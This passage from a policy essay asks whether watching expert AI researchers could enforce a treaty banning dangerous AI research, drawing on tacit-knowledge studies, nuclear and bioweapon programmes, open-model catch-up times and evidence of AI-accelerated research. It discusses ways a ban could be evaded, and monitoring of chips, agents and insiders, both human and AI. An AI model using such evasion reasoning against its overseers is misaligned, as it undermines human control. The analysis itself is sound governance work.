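The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have each government keep in contact with researchers in areas "adjacent" to the banned research, and it suggests interviewing them and monitoring where they work. To decide whether neuroscience is adjacent, officials would have to guess whether a new AI method will come from it. Including neuroscience would mean watching a whole discipline in which almost nobody is doing anything dangerous, but officials who left it out might miss the researcher who develops the method.

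Scher points out that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs a lot of chips. That often makes researchers who are improving current models easier to detect, but it helps very little in detecting work on a method that needs only ten H100s from start to finish.

A lone discoverer would probably not stay alone. Luan praises newcomers but wants to surround them with a few people who have learned from earlier training attempts. An outsider with a promising idea would probably look for such colleagues, or for money, and so meet people already on the list. Many would simply publish. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and suggests doing the same for AI. But other readers would find the paper at the same time as the search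 did, and if the method needed little computing power, many of them could use it.

After publication, the people to worry about are those who use the method, and a list of today's experts is a poor guide to who they will be. Luan, for example, was counting people he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute". At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the 10,000 H100s for a large training run cost around $310 million, so almost nobody can attempt one without persuading a company to hand over its cluster. Ten H100s cost about $310,000, which many small firms and some individuals could pay without needing anyone's trust.

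Some invented numbers make the effect clearer. Suppose a list has *n* people on it, another *m* people have basic skills, and each person on the list is *r* times as likely as each person off it to build the dangerous system first. The chance that the builder is on the list is then *nr*/(*nr* + *m*). With 5,000 people on the list and 5 million off it, the results are:

| Advantage of a listed person (*r*) | Chance that the builder is on the list |
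|---|---|
| 100,000 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 1% |

As long as training needs a huge cluster and an experienced team, *r* is very large, and a list of 5,000 people covers nearly all of the risk. A cheaper method removes the advantage of access to chips and leaves the advantage of skill, which lasts only as long as the method is hard to learn.

Even a much longer list could miss the builder. If *r* were 100, the list would need about 50,000 people to have an even chance of including the builder, and more if the people added were less likely to succeed than the original 5,000. An even chance might be enough for a research ban, which can tolerate gaps, but not for a policy meant to replace limits on chips.

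## Whether skill stays scarce once methods are published

A list of experts stays useful for longer if reading about a method is not enough to learn it. Sociologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by following scientists trying to copy one another's work. Many of these scientists failed even with good documents, which sociologists usually attribute to tacit knowledge.

### Tacit, secret and laborious knowledge

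Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and contact with skilled people, and that written instructions don't fully convey. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term, and explained it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can ride a bicycle, but few could explain how they keep their balance, and nobody learns it from a manual. Explicit knowledge can be passed on in writing. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie: "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols."

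Outsiders may also lack knowledge for simpler reasons. The knowledge may be secret, meaning someone could write it down but chooses not to share it, or laborious, meaning anyone could work it out with enough time and money. The reason matters to a government that wants to keep a skill scarce, because each kind spreads differently.

| Why outsiders lack the knowledge | Example from AI | How they could get it |
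|---|---|---|
| It is tacit | Recognising early that a training run is going wrong | Working with people who have done it, or long practice |
| It is secret | The mix of data behind a commercial model | A leak, a defector or a good guess |
| It is laborious | The results of thousands of small experiments | Chips, money and time |

A single leaked file can permanently expose a secret. Tacit knowledge spreads more slowly because each new group has to learn it from people or by trial and error, so it is the best reason to keep track of experts. If the knowledge simply takes a lot of work to acquire, limits on chips will probably slow its spread more than oversight of people will.

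Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether they lack a secret method or practical skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A competitor who fails to match one of these models could be missing either the recipe or experience in choosing data.

### Copying a laser

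The classic study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (1974) by the British sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America who were trying to build their own. The design was fairly simple, and scientists had published descriptions of it.

No laboratory in the study built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew the theory but had never made the device did not help, and some teams failed even after talking to an experienced builder.

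The builders passed on some knowledge they didn't realise they had. The laser worked only if one electrical lead was short, and some teams kept it short only because they had copied an earlier machine's layout. Once someone understood the reason, they could explain it in one written sentence. Tacit knowledge can therefore become explicit, often within a few years.

Rivalry also led some of the scientists to withhold part of what the copiers lacked. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer everything. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a much longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to match the result. A group in Glasgow managed it after exchanging visits with the Russians.

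These studies cover only a few laboratories, but they are enough to show that a good paper may not be sufficient for others to reproduce the work. They are less informative about software, because an AI researcher can copy another researcher's program exactly, while a physicist who wanted a TEA laser had to build one out of metal and glass.

### Nuclear weapons programmes that had the plans

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the best-known application of the idea to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons design laboratories, and studied the history of other countries' programmes. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody passed the skill on, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country that wanted them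 again would have to go through something like the original invention.

The designers insisted that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgement. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. The interviews are good evidence of how designers saw their work, but weaker evidence that they were hard to replace, because people tend to think that of themselves and these designers' laboratories had budgets to defend.

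The historical record is a better test, because two countries tried to copy an existing bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which has a chapter on the same research, gives approximate dates for each programme.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Staff who had worked on an earlier bomb design? | Began by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
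| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow. The team's scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

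Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped to write a manual from memory. Even so, building a bomb took the British longer than the original project had taken, and their design was different. Early plans had called for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but the programme had over 5,000 by 1952, not counting industrial workers. Each member of the mission had seen only part of the work at Los Alamos, and none had learned some of the practical skills needed to make the parts.

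Tacit knowledge is only one possible explanation for the delays. Every country also had to produce the nuclear material for the bomb, a huge industrial task, and the British project had to compete with other departments for skilled staff. The dates alone don't show how much each cause contributed. The British case also weakens the idea that a few experienced people can transfer a technology to a new country, since Britain had such people and still took a year longer than the Soviet Union.

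MacKenzie mentions another fact that counts against a strong version of the argument. These foreign programmes were slow, but as far as anyone knows, the first test in each succeeded. Livermore, which had decided not to copy Los Alamos, failed with its first two tests in 1953. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

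### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore tested how much an outsider could learn from open literature. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried about which countries would get the bomb next. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe how the experiment worked.

In 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, to design a credible nuclear weapon without using any classified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could have calculations done on the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer. After about three person-years of work they had a design. The laboratory's experts told them it would have exploded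 with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Unlike the scientists of the 1940s, the young physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on two decades of published physics. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, the director of the wartime project, who testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off.

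The experiment conflicts with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it seems to, because Dobson and Selden produced only a document. Nobody made the parts, found out which of them cracked or warped, or tested the result. The project's summary report estimated that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Even with a good design, a country would still need processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage large construction projects, which Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists among the requirements besides the will to build a bomb.

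The participants were also unusually able. James Frank, who edited the report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The experiment shows that a few talented newcomers can work out a secret design when they know one exists, but it does not show how long they would have taken to build it.

### Bioweapons programmes that failed with trained staff

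Biological weapons need much less industry, which makes them seem easier for a small group to make, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that they have been harder to develop than most people assume. She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and compared their programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Aum had plenty of money and university-trained scientists who could read the literature. Its biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. The Soviet programme was far larger and more successful, but even there a new plant needed experienced people from an older one before the documented process would work.

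Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference to management. Teams built skill when their members stayed together and could talk freely about what had gone wrong. Secrecy made this harder by splitting the work among groups that were not allowed to share what they had learned. If the same is true of AI, a secret laboratory evading a research ban would learn more slowly than an open one.

She has few cases, and bad leadership or poor materials, rather than a lack of tacit knowledge, could explain some of the failures. Living organisms also vary much more than software. A procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another because the organism behaves differently, whereas a program normally does the same thing on any suitable machine.

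### Is training AI more like designing or building?

Training a frontier language model is more like building a bomb than designing one, because a paper can describe the general method, but a team still has to keep the training run working on thousands of chips for weeks or months. At least three of the skills involved are partly tacit: noticing and fixing instability, choosing data, and judging which results from small experiments will hold at a large scale.

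Instability means that a model suddenly stops learning or gets worse. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained a model as big as OpenAI's GPT-3 on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the model stopped improving, the researchers returned to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Google's *PaLM* (2022) reports about 20 sudden jumps in error during a larger run. The engineers restarted from a point before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the same data caused no trouble when they tried it at another point in training, so they had a remedy they could not fully explain, which is typical of tacit skill.

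Once Meta and Google had published these remedies, others could use them without making the same mistakes first. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model without once having to go back to an earlier copy. Lacking a skill that was important in 2022 had become much less of an obstacle, though one smooth run by a strong team doesn't mean that the problem has gone away.

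Other skills have turned into software that anyone can install. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 published innovations behind two families of open models. Nine of them needed almost no computation to develop, many because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. One example is ZeRO, which saves memory by splitting a model's parameters and the numbers used to update them across many chips instead of keeping a full copy on each. Its developers needed a large cluster to test it, but anyone can now use it with a few lines of code. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations listed for its V3 model, and the rest came from other people's papers.

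Judgement about what works at scale is harder to publish. Barnett notes that papers usually leave out failed experiments and often leave out later tests of whether an idea holds up in larger models. An experienced researcher remembers some of those failures and can avoid them, while a newcomer has to repeat them, so this knowledge takes work to acquire as well as being hard to write down. Skill in choosing data is partly public. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came from public datasets, so anyone can now download the results of much of that skill, even if the best companies keep their own mixtures secret.

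Designing a bomb is the better comparison for the cheap, brain-like method that Byrnes expects. If ten H100s were enough, there would be no equivalent of the $60 million plant. The design would be a program, and anyone with a correct version could run it the same day. Researchers could also try hundreds of variations, which nobody can do with a bomb, so they would pick up the missing skill faster.

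Small programs can also behave unpredictably. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained the same system ten times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for different methods. They also found that two published versions of the same algorithm could perform very differently. A new brain-like method might be just as unpredictable at first, in which case its discoverers would keep an advantage until someone released reliable code.

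MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninvention applies only partly to AI. If a treaty stopped all frontier training for ten years, the people who know how to run huge clusters would retire or get out of practice, but the code, papers and finished models would survive on many computers. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside breaking up its materials and institutions. The loss of skill alone would achieve even less for AI than for nuclear weapons.

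### How quickly others have repeated a breakthrough

The closest thing to an Nth Country Experiment in AI took place in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and held back the largest version because it worried about misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They adapted code from another public project and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. By 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a similar model on a single machine with eight H100s in 24 hours, for $672.

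GPT-3 took much longer to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and Meta released its equivalent two years later, even though Meta had far more money and experience than two recent graduates. The main difference was probably the cost of training, since GPT-3 used vastly more compute than GPT-2. Meta may also have started late. Either way, this comparison supports controlling chips more than controlling people.

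In late 2020, Google's DeepMind showed that its system AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first gave only an outline of how it worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to matching it within seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

The team trained its model for four weeks on 64 older chips, together at most about as fast as eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are well below what MIRI's draft treaty would allow without inspection. The team came from one of the world's leading protein research laboratories, so its success is weak evidence about what amateurs could do. But it does show that experts in a neighbouring field can come close to reproducing a breakthrough from an outline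 and a demonstration.

The same thing happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, using perhaps a tenth of the compute, though the estimate for o1 is very rough. Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced the basic method about two weeks after the o1 announcement, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it. Knowing that something works seems to save rivals a lot of time, as Groves thought.

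Staff who change jobs also carry methods with them. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Collins's work suggests that such moves matter a great deal, because one colleague who has done the work before can help more than many papers. But nobody seems to have measured how much faster a company catches up after hiring such a person. Epoch AI adds that people and ideas move in both directions, so the leading companies also learn from their followers.

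### The lag of open-weight models

The time between a closed model and an open-weight model of the same ability is a running measure of how fast others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

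A measurement like this depends heavily on the tests. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* used other tests and found that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Other studies measure particular abilities or use questions that model developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests. The British government's AI Security Institute measures hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry does the same for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI gives its overall average in *Open-weight models*.

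| What the study measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking skill, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
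| Hacking skill, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The hacking figures are more useful for safety than the overall averages because hacking can do serious harm. Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking has been shrinking, and AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the best closed American models.

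None of these figures measures the effect of skill alone. Open-weight developers usually have fewer chips than their rivals, which lengthens the lag, and some companies keep their best models closed. Raschka points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer than the table shows.

The companies that catch up in a few months also have experienced researchers and large clusters, so any sensible list of experts would already include them. Their lag therefore indicates how long one listed team stays ahead of another, but it is a poor guide to how long the whole list stays ahead of everyone else.

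### Why imitation muddies the evidence

Suppose a company matches a rival's model after four months. Its researchers may have worked out the rival's methods, which would mean that the skill had spread in four months. Or they may have trained their model on the rival model's answers, which would give them a capable model without teaching them how to produce one from scratch.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this kind of distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It also doesn't require much text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of holding at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might have produced 100 billion tokens.

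Copying has limits. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but a copy with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI expects developers who want strong reasoning to still need large-scale training by trial and error, which takes expertise of their own. Imitators may also do better on familiar tests than on real work, which would fit the longer lag on private tests.

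The importance of copying should become clearer as companies get better at blocking it. If the lag grows across the industry while Chinese companies keep their staff and chips, then copying was a large part of what kept the lag short, and skill had spread less than the short lag suggests.

Whether training skill is scarce hardly matters for someone who only wants to use a dangerous model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without knowing how to train one, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. Scarcity matters more under a treaty that stops anyone from building the first such system. Violators would need the skill themselves, because they would have no model to copy and no proof that the goal was possible.

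### How long a head start skill buys

A leading developer seems to keep its advantage over another company with experienced staff and thousands of chips for roughly two to ten months after releasing a model. Skill accounts for only part of that lead, because even a company that knew exactly what to do would have to wait for its training run to finish. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a run might take. If a developer keeps a model private for several months before release, its lead is that much longer.

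There is less evidence about outsiders, but the two best cases are close to this range. Two recent graduates copied GPT-2 in six months, and academics nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in seven. In both cases the training was cheap enough for a small group. When training was too expensive for that, as with GPT-3, the delay was about two years. A fair guess is that tacit skill alone delays capable people by less than a year if they know that a method works and can afford to try it.

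The nuclear programmes took four to nine years, but they had to build an industry first, which a small group with ten chips would not need to do. If the discoverers of a method that ran on ten H100s published working code, other groups could run it within days with only enough skill to follow the instructions. If the discoverers kept their method secret and it was hard to get working, the skill to use it could stay scarce for longer, perhaps for several years, though AI systems able to do the expert's work could shorten that time.

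## What happens when AI systems do the expert's work

A skilled researcher can pass on tacit knowledge to only a few colleagues at a time. If an AI model acquires the same skill, anyone who can run the model can use it, so overseeing the experts who used to be indispensable achieves less.

### How a researcher's skill gets into a model

Language models learn about AI research from the papers and code in their training data. Much of what an expert knows is missing from that data, including the failed experiments that papers leave out. A company can fill some of the gap with its own records of what its staff tried and how it turned out. It can also give a model research tasks, such as making a program run faster, and reward the attempts that score well. People pick up tacit skill in a similar way, through practice with feedback. Training a model on such tasks works best when a computer can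 grade the answer, so it is probably better at teaching the model to fix training code than to judge which idea deserves a year's work.

Once an AI system has learned a skill, copying it is easy. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send through a one-gigabit connection. The copies can then work side by side as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent needs chips, so the companies with the most chips can run the most agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes analyst Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

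### Three stages of automation

At first, AI may speed up only people who are already experts. A list of experts would then still cover nearly everyone who matters, but each expert could do more. Missing one would therefore be a more serious mistake, and a secret project would need fewer staff, so fewer people could report it.

Speeding up researchers would also weaken a research ban like MIRI's. If AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, a ban that cut research effort to Scher's figure of 1–10% of its former level would in effect leave it at 10–100%. Required compute would then fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in about 4 to 15 years, instead of 15 to 53.

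AI may also let less skilled people do expert work, in which case the list would leave out too many people. In the earlier example of 5,000 listed experts and 5 million other people, if each expert is only 100 times as likely as another person to be the builder, rather than 1,000 times, the chance that the builder is on the list falls from 50% to 9%. A government could add names, but it would soon be keeping records on ordinary programmers.

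AI may eventually do research with little human help. Someone with the model and enough chips would then need to do little more than set a goal. Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would become "far less effective". Regular interviews with researchers, one way to enforce a research ban, would reveal much less if AI agents were doing the work and almost anyone could have started them. Barnett also expects companies to have strong incentives to build such models, partly because a model that automates research looks less dangerous than one that can cause harm directly.

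The stages can overlap. A model might do all of a team's programming by itself and still only help with the choice of experiments.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders have studied automation most closely at Anthropic. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. By its account, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had in the two years up to October 2025, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

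The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the team includes models from other companies. Progress may also have sped up only on tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and much of a researcher's work is harder to define than those tasks.

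For overseeing people, the cause of the current acceleration matters more than its speed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

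Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high for AI's share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when labour and research compute grow in proportion. Taking 55% of the 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

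Another possible cause is the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to these models. The first one came out in September 2024, well inside the period that METR's team used for comparison, so reasoning models probably explain the earlier speed-up better than the latest one.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that gain. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

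| What speeds up | By how much | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Models' overall capability | 2 times | The estimate for Anthropic |
| Discovery of better methods | 2–3 times | Training compute also raises capability, and its growth did not speed up |
| Researchers' work, at first | 4–9 times | Discovery depends about equally on labour and on compute for experiments |
| Researchers' work, after months of faster progress | About 10 times | The easier ideas are used up |

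The step from 2–3 to 4–9 comes from squaring. If discovery depends on the square root of labour, labour has to rise ninefold to triple the speed of discovery. Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

The calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased this compute in step with labour, the same discoveries would require labour to rise only two- to threefold. Even that would be a large change for a regulator who measures a research group by counting its staff.

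### A threshold met on expected progress

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for research accelerated by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that either of two developments would meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and further acceleration likely. The doubling counts if Anthropic observes or expects it.

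Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. On this evidence, Anthropic's AI is speeding up experts a great deal but is still some way from replacing them.

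Acting on expectations makes sense, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders have little information for judging Anthropic's expectations, because the company has not revealed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted forecasts from METR's report.

Specialists disagree even about whether past models crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed it. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Cotra thinks the company had crossed it by the time of the October assessment. If specialists with access to internal data disagree about this, a government could easily find out only afterwards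 that automation had undermined its list of experts.

### How much AI helps experts and novices

Studies of individual researchers are less informative than the company-wide figures. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

A controlled trial avoids that problem by comparing work done with and without AI, but such trials have become hard to run. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reposts an explanation from METR, which tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. METR had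 also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not time tasks reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

There is even less evidence about novices. The Anthropic studies covered people who already work at a frontier company, and the trial covered developers. None of them tested whether AI lets someone with no training in machine learning do an expert's research. A modern version of the Nth Country Experiment could test this by giving capable newcomers a few chips and some research agents, asking them to reproduce a method that a company has kept secret, and comparing them with experts and with newcomers who had no agents. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that AI is already increasing the number of people worth watching.

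### Whether human judgement or chips become the limit

If agents write the code and run the tests, the scarce skill may be deciding which experiments are worth running. Luan's core group of fewer than 150 people would then be even more important. Evidence from Anthropic supports this for now. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central stages of training without human help.

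That may not last. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, though extending a trend line is an unreliable way to predict a date.

Cotra's estimate also limits how much of the research can depend on human judgement. If people do part of the work at their old pace and everything else has to wait for them, research can go ten times faster only if their part was at most a tenth of the original work. Judgement is less valuable when experiments are cheap. A company planning a giant training run can't afford many mistakes, but a group testing a brain-like method on ten H100s could let agents try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever worked.

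AI agents need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold cut in research compute slows human researchers to about 35% of their previous pace. If agents do all the work and their number depends on the supply of chips, the same cut also removes nine-tenths of the labour, and progress falls to 10% of its previous pace. Limits on chips would therefore restrain a large automated research effort more than a human one. This is a good argument for controlling chips, but not for continuing to monitor people.

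It also offers less protection if dangerous training becomes cheap. Barnett warns that a model able to automate research could rapidly improve methods just by running, which takes only a few chips. A group with ten chips would have far fewer agents than Anthropic, but it might not need many to improve a method that also fits on ten chips.

A few companies currently hold the strongest models. They keep some private and could refuse a small group access to the others. These restrictions stop working once somebody steals a comparable model or releases one for download. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best public ones, so a model that can automate research might be freely available within a year or so of its first public release.

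### From watching people to controlling access

Once AI models can do expert research, governments would have more reason to control who can use the models than to watch human experts. An order in June 2026 already concerned foreign access to Anthropic's models. Companies could check who their customers are, record what agents do and refuse certain research tasks. Those tasks would be difficult to recognise, because code that makes AI training cheaper can look much like other code.

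Barnett suggests that inspectors could monitor the chips themselves, either by looking for forbidden work, including AI research, or by confirming that the chips run only approved models. If a dangerous model spread, inspectors would have to do this even for very small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He would rather governments prevent anyone from training such a model.

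Barnett's scheme lets people keep using existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. His definition of such a danger includes any model that can substantially help to develop a harmful successor. He was writing in August 2026, before METR published its findings. If AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, some existing models may already be close to meeting his definition. A treaty that left them in use would also leave them available to anyone doing forbidden research.

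Controlling access still means watching some people. According to Zinner, under a plan that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The most important people to watch would be those who can copy a model's parameters, change its safeguards or assign it thousands of chips. Some might be system administrators who have never trained a model and would not appear on any list of leading researchers. They should be easier to find than a lone discoverer, because their employer controls access and can investigate them before granting it.

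## Security clearances and nuclear secrecy as a model for vetting researchers

AI companies that want to vet staff before giving them access to a powerful model can learn from the US government, which has vetted people who work on nuclear weapons for more than eighty years. Nearly all American information about nuclear weapons is secret by law, and only people with a security clearance may see it. A clearance is an official decision, based on an investigation of someone's life, that they can be trusted with secrets.

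### Physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than the state. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that a bomb might be possible. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold results that could help Germany. This first attempt failed because communication with the leading French group was poor and some American scientists saw no need for secrecy.

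Szilard and others kept trying. In April 1940 an admiral at a government committee meeting told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. Journals held back the sensitive ones and planned to print them later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit for being first.

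One paper that scientists withheld showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and relied on heavy water instead, but never had enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

The physicists' agreement to delay publication is an encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to reach the discoverers of a cheap AI training method before they publish. But the physicists had a common enemy and worked in a small field, mostly at universities, and a few journal editors could delay nearly everything they wrote. They still took more than a year to agree. AI researchers work for competing companies and can put a paper or program online without asking an editor.

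### Information that is secret from birth

After World War II, Congress had to decide how much nuclear science to keep secret. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of a law left basic research free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them more cautious, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted almost everything.

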